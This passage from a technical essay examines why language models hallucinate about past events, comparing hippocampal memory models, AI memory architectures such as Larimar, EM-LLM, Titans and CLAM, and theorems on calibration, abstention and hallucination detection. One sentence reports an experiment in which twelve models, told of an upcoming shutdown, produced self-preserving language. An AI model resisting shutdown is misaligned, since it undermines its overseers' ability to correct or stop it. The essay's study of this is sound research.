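| Context window, compressed or extended | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain retrieval of passages | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Retrieval from a graph | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowledge editing | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
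| Context distillation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Knowledge editing changes selected weights to replace one fact. Context distillation trains a model to answer as if a text were still in its context window.

Some of these ratings are debatable. Plain retrieval gets a "no" for context because typical systems store passages with little information about their origin, but a store with timestamps would do better. The essay also describes knowledge editing as learning from a single instance, which contradicts its own table. The general pattern is still convincing, since the context window lacks only permanence and the weights are permanent but don't preserve the episode.

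The proposed remedy connects the context window and the weights through an external memory. *Encoding* moves episodes from the context window into the external memory, *retrieval* brings them back when the agent needs them, and *consolidation* gradually trains the weights on the memory's contents. None of the five properties requires the memory to indicate when it holds no episode of the kind requested, which is a serious omission for a model that has to decide whether something happened.

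### Why one learning rule is not enough

The idea of two cooperating stores comes from the theory of complementary learning systems. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) developed the theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* to explain why amnesia can erase recent memories but spare older ones. A patient known as HM, for example, could hardly form new memories of events after surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. He also lost memories of events from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more.

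In three studies, animals with hippocampal damage remembered older material better than recent material, so the memory must have changed its form or location over time. These results count against the explanation that the hippocampus holds an extra copy of each memory, which simply fades. McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus learns an event quickly and later reinstates it many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The neocortex changes a little each time, and because the reinstated events alternate with others, it can learn what they have in common.

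A simple calculation shows why one learning rate cannot do both jobs. Suppose an office tests its fire alarm on nine Mondays out of ten, and a network has learned an expectation *m* of 0.90. On the next Monday there is no test, so the outcome *v* is 0. The network updates its expectation by

*m*(new) = *m* + ε(*v* − *m*)

With a learning rate ε of 0.01, the expectation drops to 0.891, which preserves the rule but leaves almost no trace of the missed test. With ε at 0.9, it drops to 0.09, which records the missed test but nearly destroys the rule. A network with two sets of connections, one that learns fast and one that learns slowly, can keep both.

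### Familiarity from cortex, recall from the hippocampus

In *Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory* (2003), Norman and O'Reilly built the two systems as neural networks and trained both on the same lists. Each item was a pattern of 24 features, each with ten possible values.

The cortical network passes an item to a layer of 1,920 units, of which about a tenth become strongly active. Learning strengthens the connections to these units, which then suppress the rest, so a studied item produces a sharper pattern the next time it appears. The familiarity signal is a single number, the average activity of the 192 most active units, and the network cannot recall any details of the item. Similar items activate overlapping units, so a new item's familiarity rises steadily with its resemblance to a studied one, much as it would if familiarity were computed by summing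 similarities.

The hippocampal network gives each item a small set of active units that overlaps little with the sets for other items. This is *pattern separation*, and it works because so few units are active at once, as O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, explain. Part of an item can reactivate its whole set and so restore the missing features, which is *pattern completion*. The network then compares the features it has recalled with the test item:

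recall score = (matching features − mismatching features) / 24

Most new items trigger no recall and score zero. When items shared 20 per cent of their features on average, a score of 0.2 or more guaranteed that the network had studied the item.

Close copies of studied items are harder to reject. Suppose a new item shares 20 of its 24 features with a studied item and triggers recall of that whole item. Its score is (20 − 4)/24, or 0.67, well above Norman and O'Reilly's usual cut-off of 0.40, so it would be wrongly accepted as studied. For tests with close copies, they therefore treated an item as new if there was any mismatch. Someone who studied "rats" and then sees "rat" might recall the plural and so reject the singular. Recalling the correct episode can therefore give grounds for rejecting a similar event, which a familiarity score could only support.

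The format of the test also matters. The cortical network did fairly well when it chose between a studied item and a close copy, because even small differences in familiarity were reliable. It did much worse when it judged each item alone. Y.R., a patient with hippocampal damage, showed the same pattern. Orhan tested language models only in the easier format.

Pattern separation has limits. When the average overlap between items rose to 40.5 per cent, the hippocampal network recalled the features that most items shared, whether the item it was shown was new or studied. Repeated study of some items also damaged recall of the others, but not judgments of familiarity. Partial damage to the hippocampal network could make recognition worse than removing the network altogether, because unreliable recall obscured a useful familiarity signal. A poor episodic memory might likewise make a good language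 model worse at recognition than it would be with none.

### Deciding what a signal means

Getting from a memory signal to a judgment about the past takes a further step. In *An integrative memory model of recollection and familiarity to understand memory deficits*, Bastin, Besson and colleagues (2019) propose that memory relies on several systems. One represents *entities*, such as people and objects, and depends on the perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A *relational* system, centered on the hippocampus, binds entities to their contexts. If someone hears a band play the same album at two concerts, this system stores a separate memory trace for each.

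An *attribution system*, which relies on the prefrontal cortex, then interprets the signals. Repetition makes an item easier to process, but people take that ease as a sign of a past encounter only if it exceeds what they expected and they see no more likely cause, such as an unusually clear picture. Bastin and colleagues suggest that some amnesic patients stop using this cue because it has so often misled them.

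On this account, recollection can overrule familiarity, and so can a failure to recollect. People expect to remember many details of a picture they have seen. If they recall none, they tend to conclude that the picture is new, even if it seems familiar. An agent could use the same reasoning when a user asks whether it deleted a customer's database last week. If its memory reliably records such actions and contains no record of that deletion, it can reasonably answer "no".

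The model draws on a large body of brain research, but some of its proposals are untested. Its most useful idea for a designer is that the store and the judgment are separate parts, and either can fail while the other works.

### Writing to a matrix in one step

*Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) attaches a memory matrix, *M*, to a language model. An encoder turns a new sentence into a list of numbers *z*, and the system computes an address *w*, a list of shares over the rows of *M*. Writing requires no gradient descent. The system solves a least-squares problem, choosing the matrix whose contents come closest to everything it has written so far. For one new item, the update has the form

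*M*(new) = *M* + *K*(*z* − *wM*)

Here *wM* is what the memory would have returned before the write, and *K* depends on the addresses already in use. Reversing the write removes the item. To read, the system computes an address for the question and passes *wM* to the part of the model that writes the answer.

Larimar's memory binds only the context contained in the encoded sentence and keeps no separate record of when the sentence arrived or who it came from. In the experiments, Larimar edited facts about as accurately as the leading methods and several times faster. Pink and colleagues note that it also recalled more facts over long contexts than ordinary models did. They add that its developers tested single-step changes to facts, not whether it could learn wholly new facts from a single exposure.

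Reading from such a matrix always returns something. Suppose *M* has two rows that hold the values 5 and 9. The address (1, 0) returns 5 and (0, 1) returns 9, but (0.5, 0.5) returns 7, a value nobody stored. Larimar has an optional safeguard, a scope detector that checks whether a question is similar to anything in memory. If it isn't, the model answers from its weights instead of abstaining. The detector's result is close to a signal that an episode exists, but it measures only similarity.

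### Dividing the text at surprises

EM-LLM, which Fountas and colleagues describe in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024), keeps the record in a form that attention can already read. While a transformer works, it saves two lists of numbers for every token in each attention layer, a key for matching and a value to pass on. EM-LLM divides these saved tokens into events. It starts a new event at token *t* when

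−ln *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier text) > μ + γσ

The left side is the token's surprise, the same quantity as the training loss. On the right, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of surprise over a window of recent tokens, and γ sets how unusually surprising a token must be to mark an event boundary. A second step shifts the boundaries so that tokens within an event resemble one another more than they resemble tokens in neighbouring events.

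To read from memory, each layer compares the current query with a few representative tokens from every event, fetches the best-matching events, and adds some of the events that came just before or after them. People also tend to recall neighbouring events together. The context bound to each event is therefore its own tokens in order and its place in the sequence. It includes a date or a speaker only if the text does.

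EM-LLM outperformed earlier retrieval methods on tests of long documents, and Fountas and colleagues report searches across 10 million tokens. But like most retrieval systems, it fetches the best matches even when they are poor. It gives the model better material for an answer but no separate signal that an episode exists.

### Weights that change during use

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024) goes further and lets part of the network keep learning while it reads. The memory is itself a small neural network, *M*, that learns to turn keys into values. For each token, the system computes a key *k* and a value *v*, and measures the error

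ℓ = ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²

It then updates the memory's weights in two steps:

*S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

*M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The slope ∇ℓ is large when the token is surprising given what is in memory, so θ∇ℓ writes surprising material most strongly. *S* carries over some of the surprise from preceding tokens, since the tokens after a surprising one may also matter. The gate α erases part of the old memory, and the network computes η, θ and α as it processes the text. To read from memory, the network passes a query through *M* without changing *M*'s weights.

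The keys and values can reflect surrounding words, but the memory keeps no list of separate occasions. Behrouz and colleagues report that their model is better than others at finding a planted fact in texts of more than 2 million tokens. A successor, *ATLAS* (2025), fits the memory to a window of recent tokens at once, not only to the latest one. The memory still learns by reducing its error, though, so it learns little from something it already predicts.

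### An alarm that rings every Monday

The fire alarm example shows how this affects questions about whether something happened. Suppose a Titans-like memory has a single weight *m*, starting at 0, and a report of a completed test has the value 1. The error is (*m* − 1)² and its slope is 2(*m* − 1), so with θ at 0.25 and no momentum or erasure, each report closes half the remaining gap between *m* and 1.

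| Report of a test | Memory's prediction before the report | Change made by the report |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second Monday | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Third Monday | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| Tenth Monday | 0.998 | 0.001 |

Suppose somebody later asks whether the test took place on the eleventh Monday. The weight is 0.9995 if it did and the model read a report of it, and 0.9990 if it didn't and nobody mentioned it. Both values are close to a firm "yes", and thousands of other updates would hide the difference. The tenth and eleventh tests were as real as the first, but the rule hardly recorded them because the memory already predicted them.

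A cancellation has the opposite effect. If the model reads that there was no test on the eleventh Monday, the value is 0, the error is nearly at its maximum, and the weight falls to 0.4995, which halves the evidence for the ten tests that took place.

Including the date in the key would help, because the memory would have to learn a separate value for each Monday. The benefit depends on how different the keys are. If a simple linear memory holds one Monday perfectly and the next Monday's key overlaps with it by 90 per cent, the memory already predicts 0.9 for the new day, an error of only 0.1.

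EM-LLM fails in a milder way, because it saves every token and uses surprise only to place boundaries between events. Suppose a new event starts when a token's surprise exceeds 3. If the first report of a test begins with a token of probability 0.01, its surprise is 4.6, so a new event starts there. By the tenth report, the probability might be 0.60 and the surprise 0.5, so the report is stored in the middle of a longer event and is harder to retrieve separately.

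Surprise is roughly the opposite of familiarity, so a memory that records only surprising events is selecting them by familiarity. An event that resembles many others is the least likely to get its own entry. This makes sense for predicting text with limited capacity, but not for keeping a record of what happened.

### An adapter and a buffer

The design closest to complementary learning systems is Carried Latent Adapter Memory (CLAM), from *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026). It has a slow part and a fast part, though even the slow part is ready in seconds.

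The slow part produces an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights of an otherwise frozen model. Each change is the product of two thin matrices. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, matrices of the thickness used here would need 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training an adapter on every user's conversations would be slow, so CLAM uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It reads each session and folds the result *x*ₜ into a fixed-size state *Q*:

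*g*ₜ = σ(*W*[*x*ₜ; *Q*ₜ₋₁] + *b*)

*Q*ₜ = LN((1 − *g*ₜ)*Q*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ)

The function σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. The gate *g* sets how much of the old content to replace in each slot of the state, and LN rescales the result to stop it drifting. If a slot holds 4, the new value from the session is 10 and the gate is 0.25, the slot becomes 5.5 before rescaling. After the last session, the hypernetwork converts the state into an adapter in a single pass.

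The fast part, called the episodic buffer, is an ordinary search over the original sessions. It splits them into pieces of up to 1,800 characters, stores each piece with its session's date, retrieves the five pieces closest to the question and puts them in chronological order. The model answers with the adapter in place and these pieces in its context window, but only the buffer links words to a date.

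Suri and Manocha trained the hypernetwork on conversations with invented people. Without retrieval, the adapter had to reproduce the answers of a larger model that could read the full history. They then tested CLAM with three open models on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. A language model judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it accepted.

| | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen3, 4B | Mistral, 7B |
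|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: adapter only | 21.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| All questions: buffer only | 40.6 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| All questions: both | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| Questions about time: adapter only | 5.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Questions about time: buffer only | 19.6 | 22.7 | 26.8 |
| Questions about time: both | 27.4 | 31.8 | 39.6 |

Adding the adapter to the buffer improves scores by 7 to 11 points, so the two seem to hold somewhat different information. Even when the model had exactly the right passages, the adapter added about 5 points for Gemma and Qwen, though nothing for Mistral. On its own, the adapter does worst on questions about time, as expected of a memory that retains general patterns better than specific events.

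The size of the gain is less certain. It shrinks to 2.9, 2.0 and 0.5 points under a stricter measure, which requires the response to contain the reference answer. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the measure rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and three other judging models agreed with the first on 90 to 95 per cent of a sample. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, the gain over the buffer was between 1.7 and 6.4 points, but the uncertainty ranges included zero.

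The gate seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Replacing the whole state at every write lowered the adapter's score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Resetting the state before each session lowered the score by about 5 points with Gemma and Qwen, but raised it slightly with Mistral.

### Better recall or a record of the episode?

CLAM helped most on the 36 per cent of LoCoMo questions for which the buffer failed to find the evidence, where the adapter added 12 to 15 points. This helps users who want more correct answers, but it also means that the model answers more questions about the past without a record to support them. Some of those answers may rest on real traces of the conversations, and others may be plausible guesses that happen to be right.

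Only unanswerable questions could separate the two. Suri and Manocha included some in the training data. In one example, a man has mentioned learning the saxophone, someone asks for his teacher's name, and the right response is that the conversations don't contain it. But they left such questions out of both evaluations, and the judge counted a refusal as wrong whenever the reference gave a real answer, so always guessing would not have lowered a system's score.

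| Design | Write rule | Read rule | Context bound to the item | Separate signal that an episode exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal network of Norman and O'Reilly | Strengthens links within a small, distinct set of units | Completes the pattern from a part | All features present at study | Yes: the recall score, usually zero for new items |
| Larimar | Least-squares update of a matrix | Weighted sum of rows | What the encoded text contains | Partly: an optional check of similarity |
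| EM-LLM | Saves all tokens, divided at surprises | Closest events and their neighbours | Order and surrounding tokens | No |
| Titans | Step proportional to the error | Pass through the memory network | What the keys and values contain | No, though its surprise is a sign of novelty |
| CLAM | Gated state, turned into an adapter; dated text in a buffer | Adapted weights and the five closest pieces | Date and surrounding turns, in the buffer only | No |

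The hippocampal network is the only one in the table that both retrieves an episode and measures how well it fits the question. It measures the fit by comparing the retrieved features with the test item one by one, which does not require a brain-like network. A developer could add this comparison to EM-LLM or to CLAM's buffer by having a program check the person, action and date in each retrieved piece against those in the question. If the question is about the eleventh Monday and every retrieved piece is about an earlier one, the mismatch is a reason to abstain, or to answer "no" if the buffer is complete.

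### Interference, cost, forgetting and privacy

Some critics doubt that models need an episodic memory, because context windows keep growing. Pink and colleagues answer that a designer would have to know in advance how far back an agent will need to look, and that very long windows either take too much computation or require compression that may discard vital details. CLAM's evaluation offers some support for their argument. Llama 3.3 70B, with the entire history in its window, scored 68.3 per cent on LoCoMo, whose histories run to about 24,000 tokens, but only 33.5 per cent on LongMemEval-S, where they run to about 109,000. All three smaller models with CLAM outscored it on the second test. But the two tests also had different questions, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so newer models' scores may drop less on long histories.

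Others accept the need for memory but think a well-organised external store would be enough. The essay replies that such a store grows without limit unless something removes old entries, and that consolidation would save their lessons first. (It also calls for better tests, such as one of whether a model remembers the order of events.)

The two stores are meant to limit interference, but it can still occur within each. Successive edits to a model's weights disrupt one another. In Suri and Manocha's experiments, a model with all its weights trained on a user's history scored 33 to 39 per cent on LoCoMo but only 5 to 8 per cent on the longer histories. Their adapter alone scored lower on the same LoCoMo questions, at 18 to 22 per cent, but fell only to about 15 per cent on the longer histories. A fast store suffers interference when pattern separation fails, and an agent that sends hundreds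 of nearly identical invoices would strain that separation.

The designs differ widely in how much storage and computation they need. EM-LLM has to keep the saved keys and values of the whole history, which Pink and colleagues consider impractical over long periods. Titans stays the same size however long the history, but it has to compute updates as it reads. CLAM's adapter also has a fixed size, but its buffer keeps growing. CLAM took about 10 seconds to process a LoCoMo conversation with Qwen, compared with 201 seconds for Mem0, a system that extracts facts with a language model. Those figures exclude the time needed to train CLAM's hypernetwork, which has to be retrained for every new base model.

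Of the objections, forgetting bears most directly on whether a system can establish that something happened. A memory of fixed size must lose details, and the usual reply is to consolidate old episodes into the weights before deleting them. But consolidation keeps what many episodes have in common. If an agent trains on a year of alarm tests and then deletes the entries, it can still report that the office tests its alarm on Mondays, but it can no longer determine whether the office did so on a particular Monday. The event has passed from episodic to semantic memory, and the agent must again rely on familiarity to answer questions about it. The adapter's scores of 5 to 10 per cent on questions about time suggest that consolidation preserves little about the particular occasion. A system that needs to answer questions about past events would also have to keep the dated entries, which takes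 more storage.

A user may also want the agent to forget a session for privacy. A dated entry in a buffer is easy to delete, and the user can check that it is gone. But nobody can read a session stored in an adapter the same way, or simply remove it, since each session changes a shared state. Larimar's reverse write is one way to remove facts, at least those that entered the memory as separate items. With CLAM, a developer could delete the session and rebuild the adapter from the user's other conversations, which should take seconds, but only if the service has kept them in full.

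## The view that text alone cannot teach what happened

Labels, records and episodic memories are all additions to a model that learned by predicting text, and some critics think the problem starts with that kind of learning. They argue that people can tell what happened from what merely sounds right because they have experienced events. In their view, a model that has only read about events lacks something that no added memory can supply, so the solution would be to change what models learn from.

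### Remembering how one learned

In *Knowledge and memory*, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) argues from his own experience as a programmer. He asked Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby, and it suggested three methods (named commands) that did not exist. He admits that he would have typed the same names if challenged to guess. He didn't guess, because he checked his memory and found no record of learning them.

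He can't connect every Ruby method to the time and place where he learned it, but he feels "some tag, some tether" on the ones he knows. In his view, a model's weights are closer to DNA than to memory, because the model inherits them and never lived through their contents. He compares the context window to notes that someone finds on waking in a hotel room and doesn't remember writing. He expects hallucination to remain a huge problem until a new kind of model, in some real sense, lives in the world.

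He treats a failure to recollect as evidence, as people do in the account of Bastin and colleagues. But his "tag" fits poorly with the source monitoring framework, in which memories carry no label. Experience of the world also doesn't prevent false memories, since some people vividly remember a seahorse emoji that never existed.

Sloan presumably also learned many of his Ruby methods by reading about them. If so, he avoids inventing methods because he remembers the reading, and a model with a good episodic memory of its training might do the same from text alone. A better argument for experience, which Sloan doesn't make, is that programmers run their code. Ruby reports an error when a program calls a method that doesn't exist, and anyone who has guessed a few method names has seen that error.

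### A network that has to continue

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer architecture itself, which it calls a coherence engine. The model produces each token to fit the ones before it, and attention makes the whole passage consistent. The training loss rewards text that resembles human writing, and later training rewards complete answers. Nothing in this process compares the text with anything outside it.

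They draw on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain what is missing. Heidegger held that things make sense through their place in a life with a past, a future and concerns. A hammer, for example, is first of all something to build with. They argue that tokens in a transformer relate only to other tokens, in a "flat" space of meanings. A model asked to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may describe the influence fluently because the two names occur near the same topics. A person who understands that historical events happen in order would rule it out, since Aristotle died some 1,900 years before Galileo was born.

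They acknowledge that the same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked directly, and that newer models are less likely to make the mistake. They think the improvement filters out errors without fixing the underlying flaw. But if the model can supply the dates, it has learned the chronology from text and is failing to apply it.

They also claim that a transformer has no option to suspend, defer or abstain. It must produce a token at every step until the reply ends, but those tokens can form the sentence "I don't know". Gemma 2, a transformer, declined to answer questions about the imaginary Wilson Brown. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute part of the problem to training that penalises refusals and propose training objectives that reward abstaining, which would not require a different architecture.

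Their evidence includes seven outputs from GPT-4. One says that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950, and another moves a flashlight from the drawer, where the prompt put it, to the shelf with the batteries. Both are plainly errors. In a third, the prompt begins a story in which John meets Sarah at a train station and gives her something, and the model continues with "assignment she had requested via email". They classify this as a social failure, though it is hard to see what is false about it. There is no comparison with a different kind of network, so the cases can't show that the transformer is to blame. (They describe them as illustrative and call for systematic tests.)

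In a separate experiment, they told twelve models about an upcoming shutdown. Adding a written reminder that the model had no self or goals reduced self-preserving language in most of them. The reminder was only text, yet it supplied at least some of the constraint that a network trained on text supposedly can't have.

They propose building in constraints such as the order of events, regularities of cause and effect, and the uses of objects. They don't think this requires a biological body, though it may require some artificial equivalent of caring about outcomes. A world model, a system that predicts how situations develop, might learn such constraints from video or from taking actions.

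Constraints of this kind would rule out Galileo teaching Aristotle, because it was impossible. They would help much less in determining whether the old bridge collapsed on the night of 3 March, because both a collapse and its absence are consistent with everything we know about time, causes and bridges. However well a system understands the world in general, it needs evidence from that night to find out which happened.

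### Birthdays that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the shortage of evidence mathematically precise. It proves that a model trained to predict text well will invent some kinds of facts at a certain rate, for reasons "having nothing to do with the transformer LM architecture". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer.

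Arbitrary facts are facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, four give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of an obscure person who appears nowhere else. The share of statements about people mentioned only once is therefore 20 per cent. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new.

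The people mentioned once therefore serve as a gauge of how many others the training text has missed. An ideal memory could hold every birthday it had read, including those it had read only once. It would still have no information about the missed people, and a model that imitates the statistics of its training text will produce dates for them anyway. The theorem gives a minimum error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

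Here *s* is the share of training statements about people mentioned only once, *m* is the number of wrong dates available for each person (364), and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in real text. Ordinary training keeps δ small because correcting any such gap would lower the model's loss.

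The table works out the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model when 20 per cent of the statements are about people mentioned once.

| | 10,000 statements | 100 million statements |
|---|---|---|
| Share about people mentioned once | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Less the allowance for wrong dates | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Less the allowance for chance | 0.903 | 0.015 |
| Minimum error rate | none | 0.180 |

The theorem sets no minimum error rate for the small set. For the large set, it shows that, with 99 per cent probability, the model gets at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. A second part of the theorem shows that some calibrated model gets no more than 20.1 per cent wrong, so the 18 per cent minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

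The assumptions are strict. Each answer must be random and independent of the others, with only one way to write it. The questions must come from the same mixture as the training text, and that text must contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations in practice, where text does contain errors. The result covers only base models, not chat assistants.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't account for every invention. They find no statistical reason for a model to make up facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, such as references to books and articles. In *The teacher lies sometimes*, Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude for books on a semi-obscure subject and getting six titles, none of them real. Three of the listed authors did exist, and one had spent a whole career on the subject. Real books on it presumably appeared more than once in the training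 text, so the shortage of evidence that the theorem describes probably doesn't explain the invented titles. They look more like the errors a model makes when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact.

The mathematics also gives little support to the idea that a different kind of input would solve the problem. The analysis applies to any system that fits a distribution of examples, and Kalai and colleagues allow those examples to include images and other media. A model trained on office recordings would have to guess the unpredictable details of unrecorded days, just as a text model has to guess the missing birthdays.

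### Can a model escape by being badly calibrated?

Since the minimum falls as δ rises, a badly calibrated model might seem to escape it. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this doesn't help as long as the model makes statements that were not in its training text. They call the total probability it gives to such statements its innovation. Their main assumption is that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If that likelihood is *q* and the innovation is *g*, the expected share of false statements in the model's output is

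*g*(1 − *q*)

If *g* is 0.10 and *q* is 1/365, the share is 0.0997, so nearly every new statement is false, regardless of the model's calibration. More training text alone doesn't fix this if the model keeps making new statements.

The assumption is realistic for birthdays but not for most events. Someone who reads that a bridge collapsed on 3 March can infer that no lorries crossed it on 4 March, though nobody wrote that down. The assumption would also fail with a sensor or a register, because either would make some unseen statements much more credible than others.

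Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework does not include whether a statement is true. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. If the source is a forum where people recall a seahorse emoji, their recollections count as facts. A correct statement about a private telephone call would count as a hallucination if the forum never mentioned the call. In the terms used here, the original theorem is about exposure and texts that might have been written. It applies to occurrence only if we assume that the source contains nothing false.

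### Abstaining, and what it scores

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable. A program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated and not much use for conversation. A chat model can likewise depart from the statistics of its training text and say it doesn't know.

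"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models seldom abstain because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

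OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table below include penalties that SimpleQA doesn't use.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
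| Score if each error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Under the usual grading, o4-mini scores two points higher than the more cautious model, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. It would also put both models below zero, the score of a program that always abstained, because even the more cautious model was wrong on more than half the questions it answered. That model wasn't told of a penalty, though, and might have abstained more if it had been.

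For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for an error. If an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Their text gives 2, which doesn't follow from their formula. A model that is 60 per cent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. At 90 per cent, it would expect 0.6 points and should answer.

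Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of this argument in *Nature* under a new title that emphasizes grading, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If they are right, much of the confident invention that critics attribute to a lack of experience is a habit that better tests could discourage. But better grading adds no evidence, so a model that has learned to abstain about the bridge still can't tell a user whether it fell.

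### True statements are not enough

Apart from its errors, training text consists of examples of what is true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether such examples are enough to catch a model's false statements. They imagine a detector that reads true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each one, it judges whether the model ever hallucinates. The detector has no time limit, but it must eventually reach the right verdict and never change it.

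They prove that such a detector exists only if the same stream of true statements would eventually identify which possible world is real. For most collections of possible worlds, it would not. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this is because true statements never provide a counterexample to a picture of the world that is too broad.

Suppose an office tests its fire alarm every day, either for ever or until some unknown day when it stops, and a model generates the claim that there is a test every day. A detector repeatedly receives a record that a test took place on day 1. If that was the only test, the claim is false, so a working detector must eventually report a hallucination. The detector receives a record of the day 2 test only after it has made that report. If the tests stopped there, it must report a hallucination again, and the same can happen for day 3 and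 every later day. If this continues for ever, there was a test every day and the claim was true. The detector has then wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times, which breaks the requirement that it settle on the right verdict.

Adding false statements labelled as false removes the difficulty. The detector treats the model as sound by default. When it receives an example such as "there was a test on day 6: false", it checks whether the model makes that claim and, if so, reports a hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of possible worlds.

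Their proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, and it sets no limit on how long the detector must wait. They leave open how many false examples a practical detector would need and what happens if some labels are wrong, and their setting doesn't include questions from users. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can catch most hallucinations by hiring a few thousand fact-checkers, though it does explain why the fact-checkers' corrections are more useful than another million true sentences.

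The result gives some support to the argument from experience, because text contains few reliable denials. Newspapers report that a bridge fell, but hardly ever that it stood all night, which a camera left running until morning would show. But text can contain denials too, in corrections, court judgments and complete lists such as Unicode's. The theorem requires labelled falsehoods, which can come from either text or cameras.

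### Missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge

If lack of experience causes hallucinations, it should mainly cause the ones where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues give a way to separate these from other hallucinations in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and settings for how it chooses tokens, without adding any hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a *confabulation*. If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once, they count the response as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination.

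The term "semantic illusion" comes from an experiment on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. The table breaks down the models' wrong answers when every instruction demanded an answer, and when one instruction also invited the model to say "I don't know".

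| | Answer demanded | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most cases of confabulation became cases of expressed uncertainty. A case got that label if the model admitted uncertainty in even one of many attempts, so the models may still have answered most versions confidently. Even so, the change is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer can't abstain.

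The share of semantic illusions probably overestimates how often the models misapply knowledge. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only about 17 per cent of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama about 13 per cent. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each of ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers warn that the share could also be too low, because a paraphrase they didn't try might have turned a confabulation into a semantic illusion.

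A lack of experience could at most explain confabulations. In a semantic illusion, the model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, and people with a lifetime of experience make the same mistake about Moses. The answer that Galileo taught Aristotle is also a semantic illusion if the model can give their dates when asked. Even the confabulations in this study don't show a limit of learning from text, since the questions came from quizzes whose answers people had already written down. A larger model, or one trained on more text, might well have answered correctly.

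Methods that supplied knowledge from outside corrected only about 20 per cent of the confabulations they detected. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often didn't include the missing fact. A sensor pointed at the wrong thing would have the same problem.

### What sensors, tools and consequences could settle

Neither Sloan's essay nor the transformer critique reports a test in which a model gained sensors or faced the consequences of its claims. We can still ask what evidence would settle particular claims.

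| Claim | What would settle it | Would experience help? |
|---|---|---|
| A Ruby method exists | Running the code | Yes, within seconds |
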